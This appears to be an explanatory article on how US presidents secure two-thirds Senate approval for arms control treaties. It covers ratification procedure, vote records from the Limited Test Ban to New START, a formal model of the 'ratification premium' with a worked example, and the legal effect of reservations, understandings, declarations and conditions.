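# How US presidents win Senate votes for arms control treaties: conditions, side payments and deals

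## How the Senate votes on an arms control treaty

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can make treaties only with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, and two thirds of the senators present must agree. This is a formality for most treaties. In the closing minutes of its 1998 session, for example, the Senate approved thirty with a single vote. Arms control treaties, which limit or ban particular weapons, have generally been among the most controversial and the ones on which senators spend the most time, according to *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study the Congressional Research Service wrote for the Senate. A president can have a comfortable majority for such a treaty and still be several votes short of two thirds. Presidents have usually had to bargain for those last votes, from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which barred its parties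 from testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground, to New START in 2010, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

### From signature to ratification

The president chooses and instructs the negotiators, then decides whether to sign the resulting treaty. Signing does not put the treaty into force. The secretary of state submits the text to the president, who sends it to the Senate with a detailed analysis of its provisions and a message asking for consent. There is no deadline for doing so, and on rare occasions a president has signed a treaty and never sent it.

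In the Senate, the treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. Other committees, such as Armed Services and Intelligence, often hold their own hearings on an arms treaty, but only Foreign Relations can write the resolution of ratification, according to *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010), a primer from the Council for Livable World, an arms control advocacy group. The Senate's final vote is on this resolution rather than on the treaty itself. The resolution can be a single sentence of consent, or it can include many pages of conditions, a loose term for several kinds of attached statements that differ in legal force. The resolution for the 2002 Moscow Treaty was longer than the treaty.

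After the committee reports the treaty, it goes onto the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations awaiting action, and must wait there for a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the floor procedure. Senators may begin by proposing amendments to the treaty's text, though they frequently agree to skip this stage. They then turn to the resolution of ratification, consider the committee's proposed conditions before those of individual senators, and finally vote on whether to consent to ratification.

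Amending a treaty's text is a drastic step because the other country has to accept the change. Senators agreed to amendments to a treaty on the Panama Canal in 1978, so the Council for a Livable World overstates the case when it says the Senate has never amended a treaty. But the attempts to rewrite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988 and New START in 2010 all failed, and senators with a complaint about an arms treaty now normally put it into the resolution of ratification.

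After the Senate consents to a treaty, its resolution goes to the White House, and the president decides whether to ratify. The president may sign an instrument of ratification, reopen talks with the other side, or do nothing, and so can still abandon a treaty if the Senate has attached unacceptable terms. A treaty between two countries usually takes effect when they exchange their instruments of ratification, and a treaty among many countries when enough of them have deposited theirs at an agreed place.

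### Two thresholds

Conditions, amendments and almost all procedural motions need a simple majority. Consent to ratification needs two thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, 51 can add or remove a condition, 67 are needed for consent, and 34 can block the treaty.

The lower threshold protects a treaty against killer amendments, which would end the treaty if adopted because the president or the other party to the treaty could not accept them. In 1963 John Tower, a Texas Republican, proposed a reservation that would have delayed the test ban until its original parties had revised it to provide for on-site inspections. It lost 16 to 76, according to *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The next day the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, by Voteview's count.

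Beating such a proposal is much easier than winning consent. In 2010 Republicans tried to add language to the preamble of New START about the link between long-range and shorter-range nuclear weapons. The amendment failed by 32 to 60, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 283*, which is a rout by the standard of a simple majority. The same 60 to 32 split on the treaty itself would have defeated it, since two thirds of 92 votes is 62. (Some of the 32 were not really opponents. Scott Brown of Massachusetts voted for the amendment and later for the treaty.)

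Presidents bargain for the votes between these two thresholds. A president with 60 firm votes can defeat unwanted changes to the text but still needs seven more senators, who know it. The Congressional Research Service observes that senators in the minority sometimes seem to have more influence over a treaty than their colleagues, because the president has to make special concessions to win them. A president whose opponents hold the majority is in a weaker position, because 51 of them could add a condition to the resolution that made the treaty unusable for the president, and the treaty's supporters would then be voting on that version.

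Absences can affect the outcome because the two-thirds requirement counts only senators who vote. A treaty passes if the yes votes are at least twice the no votes, or Y − 2N ≥ 0, where Y is the number voting yes and N the number voting no. Turning an opponent into a supporter raises Y − 2N by three, while persuading the same opponent to stay away raises it by two. A supporter who misses the vote lowers it by one.

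New START passed by 71 to 26, so 97 senators voted and the treaty needed 65 of them rather than 67. All three absentees were Republicans. When the Senate approved the START II treaty on long-range weapons in 1996, Voteview recorded 87 votes to 4. With 91 senators voting, 61 could have approved the treaty and 31 could have blocked it. Attendance can fall much further on obscure subjects. In the early 1950s the Senate approved consular agreements with Ireland and Britain with two senators present, and it moved towards roll-call votes after the bad publicity that followed. A tax treaty with Britain failed in June 1978 by 49 to 32, five short of the 54 votes it needed from the 81 cast. The Senate agreed to reconsider the treaty and approved it four days later by 82 to 5.

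### Who controls the calendar

The vote count matters only once a vote is scheduled. Treaties that lack support more often stall in committee or on the Senate calendar than lose a floor vote. No rule forces a treaty out of the Foreign Relations Committee if the committee does not act, so its chair has a good deal of leverage. The majority leader has similar leverage over treaties the committee has reported, because the leader normally moves to take them up.

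Treaties stay pending from one Congress, the two-year term between elections, to the next. If the Senate has not finished with a treaty when a Congress ends, the treaty goes back to the committee, which has to report it again. President Ford submitted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, in 1976, and the Senate consented in 1990, after negotiators had agreed on new verification rules.

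That rule made delay a risk for New START in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* reports that the Obama administration and its allies thought waiting for the new Congress could add six to twelve months or more. They already needed nine Republican votes and would have needed more in the new Congress, because Republicans had gained six Senate seats in the November elections. Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, said he would demand that the entire treaty be read aloud, which he expected to take up to two days. He said openly that he wanted to "run out the clock". The Republican leadership let the demand drop, but most of the Senate's shortcuts require unanimous consent, so any senator can insist on the slower procedure.

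Senators can end a long debate through cloture, a vote that limits further consideration to 30 hours. Cloture takes three fifths of the whole Senate, normally 60 votes, however many senators are absent. When nearly all senators are present, that is fewer votes than consent to a treaty requires, so a president with enough votes to win can also force the vote. Senate leaders won cloture by 87 to 6 on the first START treaty in 1992, when adjournment was close, and by 67 to 28 on New START. Opponents with less than a third of the votes can therefore only delay a treaty, though late in a Congress a delay may be enough to prevent a vote before the session ends.

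A leader can also hurt a treaty by moving fast. In October 1999 the Republican majority held a vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions, after three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee by the Arms Control Association's count. Once it was clear that the treaty lacked the votes, Democrats did everything they could to postpone the vote, according to Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999), and President Clinton asked the majority leader, Trent Lott, for a delay. Some Republicans were willing to grant one, Swan reported for Voice of America in *Senate-Test Ban Vote* (1999). The vote went ahead on 13 October, and the treaty got 48 of the 66 votes it needed.

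Two years earlier, Lott had used the same control to the opposite effect. The Senate agreed unanimously to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton (1997) thanked both Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, in his *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote*. Under a prior order, the Senate then removed the treaty from the Foreign Relations Committee and put it on the calendar (Congressional Record, 1997).

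### The record of votes

The table lists the main treaties since 1963. It names the president in office at the vote, who had not always negotiated the treaty. Clinton, for example, inherited both START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention from George H. W. Bush. The number in brackets is how many yes votes the treaty needed, given how many senators were present. A dash means that the tally gives only totals for that vote.

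| Treaty and subject | Date of vote | President | Yes–no (needed) | Party split, yes–no | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban: tests except underground | 24 Sept 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 (66) | — | Voteview |
| Non-Proliferation: spread of nuclear weapons | 13 March 1969 | Nixon (R) | 83–15 (66) | — | Voteview |
| Seabed: nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 15 Feb 1972 | Nixon (R) | 83–0 (56) | None against | Voteview |
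| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM): missile defences | 3 Aug 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 (60) | — | U.S. Army |
| INF: intermediate-range missiles | 27 May 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 (66) | — | Voteview |
| START I: long-range nuclear arms | 1 Oct 1992 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 (66) | D 55–1, R 38–5 | U.S. Senate |
| START II: deeper cuts in the same arms | 26 Jan 1996 | Clinton (D) | 87–4 (61) | — | Voteview |
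| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | Clinton (D) | 74–26 (67) | D 45–0, R 29–26 | ProPublica |
| Comprehensive Test Ban: all nuclear tests | 13 Oct 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 (66), rejected | In favour: D 44, R 4 | Voteview |
| Moscow Treaty: deployed long-range warheads | 6 March 2003 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 (64) | None against | Senate Democrats |
| New START: long-range arms, with verification | 22 Dec 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 (65) | D 56–0, R 13–26, independents 2–0 | Arms Control Association |

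Three of these figures differ from a list in the Congressional Research Service study, which other writers may well have copied. The study lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty vote as 81 to 15, but Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16* records it as 83 to 15. The study also lists 83 to 17 for both the Seabed and the ABM treaties, but nobody voted against the Seabed Treaty, and the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* gives the ABM vote as 88 to 2. The party split for the first START treaty comes from counting the names in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*.

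No treaty in the table drew more than 15 votes against it under a Republican president. Under Democrats, only START II did as well, and a Republican president had signed it. This pattern is relevant to why some presidents concede more than others to win votes. Opposition has also become concentrated among Republicans, who cast every vote against the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START. John Kerry, who managed New START on the floor, said "70 votes is yesterday's 95" to reporters the day before it passed.

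The table omits the Interim Agreement on offensive nuclear arms, which Nixon signed along with the ABM Treaty in May 1972, because it was not a treaty. The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate for consent and treated the Interim Agreement separately, describing it as limited in scope and time. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by an ordinary joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house. The House of Representatives passed the resolution by 330 to 7, in Voteview's count, and it became law on 30 September. This was legal because the statute on arms control allowed the United States to bind itself to reductions either by treaty or by legislation.

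A president who has 55 senators and a friendly House may prefer to put an arms control agreement to a majority vote in both houses, but senators have guarded against this. From 1988 they attached to arms treaties a declaration that future arms control agreements should also be treaties. In 1997 the Clinton administration wanted to use majority votes to approve a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but the Senate insisted on a two-thirds vote and the administration gave in.

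### What presidents trade

So presidents have to find the extra votes, and they can offer four kinds of thing. The first is a legal condition in the resolution of ratification, which costs the least money and lets a senator vote yes while pointing to a safeguard. The second is money, usually for weapons or laboratories that the treaty doesn't limit. In May 2010, the Obama administration pledged an extra $10 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex to try to win over Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican whose judgement on the subject carried weight in his party. The third is access, which means letting senators observe negotiations or see records that the executive branch doesn't ordinarily share. The fourth is a favour unrelated to arms. In December 2010, while New START was before the Senate, some Republicans wanted Democrats to shelve votes on an immigration bill and on gay and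 lesbian people serving in the military.

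## Why some presidents pay more for the same treaty

Republican presidents have usually won Senate votes on arms control easily, while Democrats have had to make concessions to win some of theirs. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) attributes the difference to what senators who know little about a treaty infer from the president's signature. They expect a hawk to sign only if the terms are safe. A dove, who cares more about the savings from restraint, might sign even if they were not, so senators have more reason to doubt a dove's treaty even if the text is identical. The dove can still win by making concessions to a senator whose judgement on defence the others trust. The paper calls these extra concessions the ratification premium.

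Kreps and colleagues were responding to the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that only a known anti-communist could deal with communists without looking weak. Decent evidence supports a milder version of this. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found in survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. But doves also sign treaties and sometimes get them through the Senate. Kreps and colleagues write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

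### The model

The model has three Americans and a foreign rival. The president negotiates and signs the treaty, and the pivotal senator casts the vote that completes the two-thirds majority. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence and, unlike the pivotal senator, knows as much about the rival as the president does. Kreps and colleagues leave out voters, who rarely follow these treaties closely, and the military chiefs, whose support they consider necessary but not always enough.

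Each country devotes a share of its resources to its military, mD for the United States and mF for the rival. Each American's payoff is

(1 − mD) + g·mD/(mD + mF)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the American share of the two countries' combined military effort, which represents how far the United States gets its way against the rival. The weight g is how much a person cares about that, so more hawkish people have a higher g. The three Americans' formulas differ only in g.

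A treaty calls for both sides to cut their military effort. The world is in the good state if the rival carries out its cuts and in the bad state if it keeps its forces as they were. Kreps and colleagues allow a broader reading, in which the bad state covers anything the rival might do later that would make the American cuts unsafe. The president and the endorser know which state they are in, but the pivotal senator knows only how likely each one is. The president proposes a treaty, the endorser decides whether to back it, and the pivotal senator votes.

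How much the pivotal senator can learn from the president's signature depends on whether the president would want to cut military spending even if the rival did nothing in return. A president who is dovish enough would, and can use a treaty as cover. Since this president would sign whether or not the treaty was good, the senator learns nothing from the signature. A more hawkish president signs only if the treaty is good, so the signature is enough to show the senator that it is, and the endorser has nothing to add.

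Not every hawk has this advantage. A president too hawkish to make even the smallest cut the rival would accept gets no treaty. Senators also believe a moderate dove, who wants deep cuts but would not make them in the bad state. The moderate dove's only problem is having to settle for the deepest cut the pivotal senator will accept.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. The United States and its rival both start with a military effort of 0.2. The treaty requires the United States to cut its effort to 0.1 and the rival to cut to 0.15, but a rival that cheats stays at 0.2. The rival will not accept a smaller American cut.

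The treaty saves the United States 0.1. It also lowers the US share of the combined military effort from 50% to 40% if the rival complies, and to 33.3% if the rival cheats. If g is the weight a person puts on that share, their gain from the treaty is 0.1 − 0.1g with compliance and 0.1 − 0.167g with cheating.

| Person | g | Gain if the rival complies | Gain if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
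| President | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pivotal senator | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.033 |
| Endorser | 2 | −0.1 | −0.233 |

This president gains whether or not the rival complies. A president with a g between 0.6 and 1 would gain only if the rival complied, and could win over the pivotal senator just by signing the treaty.

When the dove is president, the pivotal senator has to guess whether the rival will comply. A yes vote gains 0.02 if the rival complies and loses 0.033 if it doesn't, so it makes sense only if the senator is at least 62.5% confident of compliance. If the senator belongs to the other party and gains 0.01 from denying the president a victory, the required confidence rises to about 81%.

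The endorser could provide that confidence but dislikes the treaty whether the rival will comply or cheat. With a g of 2 and the rival spending 0.2, the endorser would like the United States to spend about 0.43, more than twice what it spends now. An unpaid endorser therefore opposes the treaty in either case, so the pivotal senator learns nothing from the opposition. To get an endorsement, the president has to pay at least 0.1 if the rival will comply and at least 0.233 if it will cheat.

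Suppose a payment costs the president half of what it is worth to the endorser. If the rival will keep the treaty, an endorsement costs 0.05 and leaves the president 0.02 ahead. If the rival will break it, an endorsement costs about 0.117, more than the 0.05 the president would gain from the treaty. The president will therefore pay for an endorsement only if the rival will keep the treaty, so the pivotal senator can rely on the endorsement even knowing that the president paid for it.

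The published proof gets to the same place by a slightly different route. In the supplement to the paper, Kreps and colleagues assume that a payment costs the president exactly what it is worth to the endorser, and that the pivotal senator can see it. An unusually large payment then gives the president away, because an endorser would demand that much only for a bad treaty. (They also assume that everyone's g is more than four times the rival's effort, which rules out a president as dovish as this one. At their one-for-one cost, this president would not buy the endorsement at all, since 0.1 is more than 0.07.)

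In practice, this inference is hard for the pivotal senator to make, because it requires seeing the whole payment and knowing roughly how much the endorser would have demanded to support a safe treaty. A spending pledge is usually public, but the endorser's minimum demand is not. If the payment included a secret favour, the senator could not make the inference at all.

The president could instead pay the pivotal senator directly. On the numbers above, 0.033 would cover the senator's loss even if the rival cheated, much less than the endorser's 0.1. Kreps and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the payment does nothing for the pivotal senator, and they acknowledge that a president could otherwise buy approval for a bad treaty. They argue that it is still better to bargain with an expert, because an honest president has to offer an expert only enough to win support for a safe treaty,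 whereas an uninformed senator needs an offer so large that a dishonest president would not match it. Another, simpler reason is probably that presidents are often several votes short, and one respected endorser can bring several senators along.

A dovish president can also avoid the premium by seeking a smaller cut. In the example, the endorser would support for free a treaty that left the United States at about 0.13. The president would gain 0.059 from that treaty, well above the 0.02 from paying for the deeper cut. Paying makes sense only because the rival insists on the deeper cut. The president could also sign a deeper treaty without an endorsement and risk losing the vote. Kreps and colleagues show that when the president does pay, the best treaty is the one that someone halfway between the president and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. More dovish presidents sign deeper cuts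 and pay more for them.

### What polarization does to the price

The side payment could be anything the endorser wants. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to senators who were wavering on the Panama Canal treaties, according to Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. But an endorser of an arms treaty has to persuade colleagues that the country will be safe, and taking an unrelated favour would undermine that. Kreps and colleagues expect the endorser to ask instead for more military effort in areas the treaty doesn't cover, which offsets some of the treaty's cuts. A dove's total military effort can even be higher than a moderate dove's, despite deeper cuts in the treaty. Voters are more likely to hear about the treaty than about the side payments, so the president still looks like a dove.

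Polarization increases what a president must give up to win a treaty vote. It widens the gap in hawkishness between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator, and it increases the other party's benefit from seeing the president fail. In the example, if that benefit reaches 0.02, the pivotal senator must be certain that the rival will comply. Above 0.02, no endorsement can help. The endorser also demands more as the partisan benefit rises, and once that demand exceeds 0.14, this president has to give up more for the treaty than it is worth.

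Polarization can also turn a moderate dove into a dove, even if the president's own views don't change. If the pivotal senator will accept only shallow cuts, more presidents would be willing to make those cuts in the bad state, so more of them have a credibility problem. Kreps and colleagues expect higher premiums and smaller reductions as a result. They also expect Democrats to use executive agreements more, since these don't need a two-thirds Senate vote.

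It is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the opposition is partisan. In the example, a senator with a g of 0.8 and a partisan benefit of 0.01 behaves like a nonpartisan senator with a g of about 0.89, because both need 81% confidence. Kreps and colleagues state that for any partisan senator, there is a more hawkish nonpartisan who would act identically.

### Two pairs of treaties

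Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control agreements since 1945 between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which were eventually approved, while Democrats signed six, of which four were approved. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the two failures were distributed at random among the fifteen agreements, there would be a one in seven chance that Democrats had signed both.

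The main test compares two pairs of treaties that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Nixon's SALT I agreements and Carter's SALT II date from the Cold War, while George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START came after it.

The Moscow Treaty is the clearest case of a president winning ratification with few concessions to senators. Negotiators took five months to agree that each side would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. The treaty had no verification system of its own. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The administration replied that inspections under the first START treaty would be enough and that relations with Russia were good. An attempt to strengthen verification lost by 45 to 50, and then every senator present voted for the treaty.

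Nixon made promises to get SALT I approved, including investment in a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". A president gives up very little by promising something he already wanted to do. Carter and Obama offered more military spending than they would have chosen. Obama won Senate approval for his treaty, and Carter came close to winning it for his before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

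These cases fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. In both pairs, the Republican's treaty came first, and relations with Moscow had deteriorated by the time the Democrat's reached the Senate. New START also had a newly negotiated inspection system for senators to object to, whereas the Moscow Treaty relied on one they had already approved. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve signals, is party loyalty combined with Democratic support for arms control. Democratic senators tend to support arms control treaties whoever signs them, and Republican senators tend to support their own president, so a Republican president can draw on both groups while a Democrat has only the first.

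The best evidence that trust matters separately from party comes from the bargaining. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that legislators would have accepted "trust us" from Bush but did not believe Obama had got the best deal available. Presidents also work hard to win over particular experts, which would be odd if senators simply voted by party. This evidence is suggestive, but McFaul lobbied for the treaty, so he is not a neutral witness.

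The measurements are less reliable. Nobody has a systematic way of ranking politicians from dove to hawk, so Kreps and colleagues use DW-NOMINATE scores, which rank them on a general left-right scale. The two Republican presidents score to the right of the pivotal senator and the two Democrats to the left, as the theory requires. But Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat whose endorsement Carter wanted, scores slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser in that position backs any safe treaty the pivotal senator would accept and asks for nothing in return, whereas Nunn demanded a larger defence budget. The most likely explanation is that Nunn was more hawkish on defence than his general score suggests. If so, the scores are also weak evidence of where the others stood.

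### Does a difficult Senate help the negotiators?

In the model, the rival offers a fixed concession and does not react to what the president promises at home. A real rival might refuse to sign if it expected the United States to build up other weapons in exchange for ratification. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered senators.

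A real rival might also concede more because the Senate is hard to please. This idea is called the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from a "manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". Putnam restated it using the "win-set", the set of agreements that a country's domestic institutions would approve. If the American win-set is small, American negotiators can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a worse deal, and the other side has to concede more. During the Panama Canal talks, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the win-set is too small, it doesn't overlap with the other side's, and there is no agreement.

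If the conjecture held for arms control, a dovish president could get the rival to satisfy the endorser and would not need to make side payments at home. Presidents do sometimes bring important senators into the talks for roughly this reason. But Kreps and colleagues point out that the endorser can't make a binding promise not to ask for more after the president has signed. By then the rival has already made its concessions, and the president still needs the vote.

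Formal models have also narrowed the conjecture. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled talks in which both negotiators need approval at home. A heavily constrained negotiator gets a better deal from a lightly or moderately constrained one, but the opposite can happen when information is incomplete. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, replaced the legislature with an election. They found that whether the conjecture holds, and whether hawks bargain better, depends on how voters judge their leaders. If voters consider what each candidate would do with an agreement, a hawk may accept worse terms than a dove would. The hawk could credibly threaten to abandon those terms later, which gives voters who dislike the deal a reason to keep the hawk in office.

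The other side's leader matters too. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, accepts that hawks are more credible at home but argues that this credibility helps only leaders who answer to voters. An autocrat has less need to persuade the public, so a dovish one can act on a preference for cooperation. Ronald Reagan's hawkish reputation helped him at home, but Goldfien argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's dovishness contributed at least as much to ending the Cold War. The article's other case, the peace between Egypt and Israel, also pairs an elected hawk with an autocratic dove. Neither case can show how a hawkish president would have done against a hawkish rival, so some of the apparent Republican advantage in the 1980s may have been due to Gorbachev.

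### Treaties that stall without being outvoted

Many treaties never reach a contested vote, including some that probably have enough support to pass. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, argue that this happens because the Senate has limited floor time and a president has limited political capital, and both would usually rather use them on domestic legislation that voters notice. A few determined opponents can make a treaty take too much time even when they are too few to defeat it. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, complained in 2009 that Senate leaders were reluctant to force votes on treaties because the debates would displace matters with "greater domestic political appeal".

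Kelley and Pevehouse tested this on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. On average, presidents took 1.8 years to send a treaty to the Senate, which took another two years to approve it. About a quarter of the treaties never completed this process.

Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents with more allies in Congress sent treaties to the Senate more slowly. They estimate that raising the share of seats held by the president's party from 35% to 50% adds nearly three years to the typical wait. The raw difference is smaller: presidents whose party had a majority sent 16% of the waiting treaties in an average year, against 20% for the others. A president with more friendly senators needs to win over fewer others, which alone would suggest a shorter wait. But Kelley and Pevehouse argue that a friendly Congress is also the best chance to pass legislation such as a health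 care bill, so presidents put that first.

The Senate also approved more multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when domestic legislation slows down, averaging 8.5 compared with 4.2 in years with no federal election. Treaties that needed further legislation to carry them out took about 40% longer. Senators' views still mattered, as treaties waited considerably longer when the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee was more conservative.

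This evidence has little direct bearing on SALT or New START, because Kelley and Pevehouse excluded treaties between two countries, most of which are routine agreements on matters such as tax and extradition. It is more relevant to worldwide agreements like the test ban, and it also gives reason to doubt the Schelling conjecture. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, said that other governments have no confidence that a president can get a controversial treaty through the Senate. A government that expects the Senate never to vote has little reason to make a major concession to win the Senate's approval.

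## Reservations, understandings, declarations and conditions: what each one does

A senator who objects to a treaty as signed may still vote for it if the Senate's consent includes language that addresses the objection. The Constitution does not mention such language. The usual justification, which Rynearson gives in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* while recalling his work drafting it for senators, is that the Senate can set terms for its consent because it can refuse consent for any reason. The Senate first set such terms in 1795, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). It approved the Jay Treaty, a commercial agreement with Britain, on condition that the two countries suspend part of an article on trade with the West Indies.

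### The five instruments

An amendment changes the words of the treaty, so the president has to reopen negotiations before ratifying. Renegotiating a treaty with many parties is so difficult that other governments usually take a significant amendment as a rejection, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study (*Senate Prints 106-71*).

A reservation changes US obligations under a treaty without changing its text. For example, when the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where that would keep civilian casualties down. In a treaty between two countries, a reservation has the same legal effect as an amendment, because each is a counter-offer that the other country can refuse. But a government may find a reservation easier to accept than a visible change to the text it signed.

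An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, without changing the obligation. For example, the United States understands "armed conflict" in a convention against nuclear terrorism to exclude riots and isolated acts of violence.

A declaration states the Senate's policy or opinion, such as its view of NATO's importance. Some declarations also have important legal effects within the United States. If the Senate declares that a treaty is not self-executing, American courts will generally not enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Senate made this declaration about the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Buys (2016), in *Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice*, points out that Congress never passed a law specifically to implement them, so people cannot rely on the covenant in American courts.

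In the narrow sense, a condition is a requirement the president must meet, such as certifying a fact or sending Congress a report. Some resolutions call these requirements provisos.

The table gives the usual position, though lawyers dispute how firmly anything except a reservation binds a president.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Must other parties accept it? | Do they receive it? | What happens if the president ignores it |
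|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Every party that agrees to it | Yes | Yes | The president lacks the Senate's consent and cannot ratify |
| Reservation | The president and US courts; it also changes the treaty for parties that accept it | Yes, if there are two parties; if there are many, each can accept or object | Yes | Other parties can hold the United States to the full obligation |
| Understanding | The president and, in practice, US courts | No, unless it really changes an obligation | Usually | The president departs from the terms of consent, but other parties may not mind |
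| Declaration | The president, if the Senate makes it binding | No | Sometimes | Senators usually have no remedy except protest |
| Condition | The president | No, unless it changes an obligation | Often not | Before ratification, the president lacks consent; afterwards, the remedy is mostly political |

Presidents have occasionally left an attachment out. In 1976 the State Department decided to leave a Senate declaration out of the documents ratifying a friendship treaty with Spain, because the declaration's language about encouraging "free institutions" was certain to offend the Spanish. Several senators protested, and the department added the declaration as an annex.

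In the nineteenth century, the Senate consented to a treaty with Native American tribes on condition that certain of them freely accepted it, but the president left this condition out of the published treaty. In *New York Indians v. United States* (1898), the Supreme Court held that the condition was not part of the treaty because the other parties had no notice of it, so the government could not rely on it in court.

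Doubts about the labels came up again in 1979, when the Foreign Relations Committee considered SALT II. Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School, told the committee that a reservation "has the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee responded by sorting its proposals into those that did not concern the Soviet Union, those that required formal notice to it, and those that required its explicit agreement. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, promised that all three kinds would bind the president equally. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but it used the same categories for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988.

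### When an understanding works as a reservation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on the subject, defines a reservation by its effect, "however phrased or named". According to a United Nations document on reservations, an interpretative declaration differs because it is meant only to clarify a treaty and does not, "at least openly", aim to change the treaty's legal effects.

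The American understanding of the Convention Against Torture is hard to defend as mere clarification, because it narrows the obligation as a reservation does. The convention covers the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental. The understanding requires that the person specifically intended the severe pain or suffering, and that mental suffering amount to "prolonged mental harm". Buys notes that neither requirement appears in the convention's definition. An official who knew that an act would cause severe pain, but did it for some other purpose, might fall outside the American definition.

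In 2014 the United Nations committee that monitors the convention asked the United States to withdraw the understanding. American courts have still applied it, reasoning that the president and the Senate agreed on it. A label can therefore be decisive in American law without being decisive in international law. If a president withholds a condition from the other parties because it is labeled a declaration, and a tribunal later finds that it was really a reservation, the United States could be in breach of the treaty.

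### The international rules

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention govern reservations. The United States has not ratified the convention, but the executive branch considers most of it a statement of existing customary law. Emory University Libraries' *Treaties and Conventions* summarises Article 19 as letting a country make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

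Under Article 20, the other parties can each accept the reservation or object to it, and a year's silence normally counts as acceptance. If the treaty only works when everyone applies all of it, every party has to accept the reservation. Under Article 21, an accepted reservation changes the treaty for both the country that made it and the country that accepted it, so either can rely on it. If a country objects but still wants the treaty in force, the part of the provision covered by the reservation does not apply between the two countries. Article 22 allows a country to withdraw a reservation at any time, and Article 23 requires countries to put reservations in writing and send them to the other parties.

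The same reservation can therefore have different results with different countries. The United States joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation requiring its specific consent before any dispute involving it could go to the International Court of Justice. Mexico and the Netherlands both objected that the reservation defeated the convention's purpose. Mexico still regards the United States as a party to the convention, but the Netherlands does not.

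These rules matter most for worldwide agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rynearson explains that when a treaty has only two parties, they compare their acts of ratification and sign a protocol of exchange if those acts are consistent.

### Treaties that forbid reservations

Negotiators sometimes ban reservations to protect a package of compromises. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits them for its main articles. The Foreign Relations Committee has repeatedly complained that these bans prevent the Senate from doing its constitutional duty, and has insisted that approving one such treaty sets no precedent for the next.

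In practice a ban is not much of an obstacle. Buys counts 59 treaties forbidding reservations that the United States has joined, and found no clear relationship between a ban and American refusal to ratify. (The Senate did reject the test ban treaty, but its opponents had plenty of other objections.)

The Senate can consent to a treaty while objecting to one of its terms. In its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate (1997) required the president to certify that the United States had told every other party that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations, despite the ban on them in Article XXII. The Senate thus defended that right without making a reservation.

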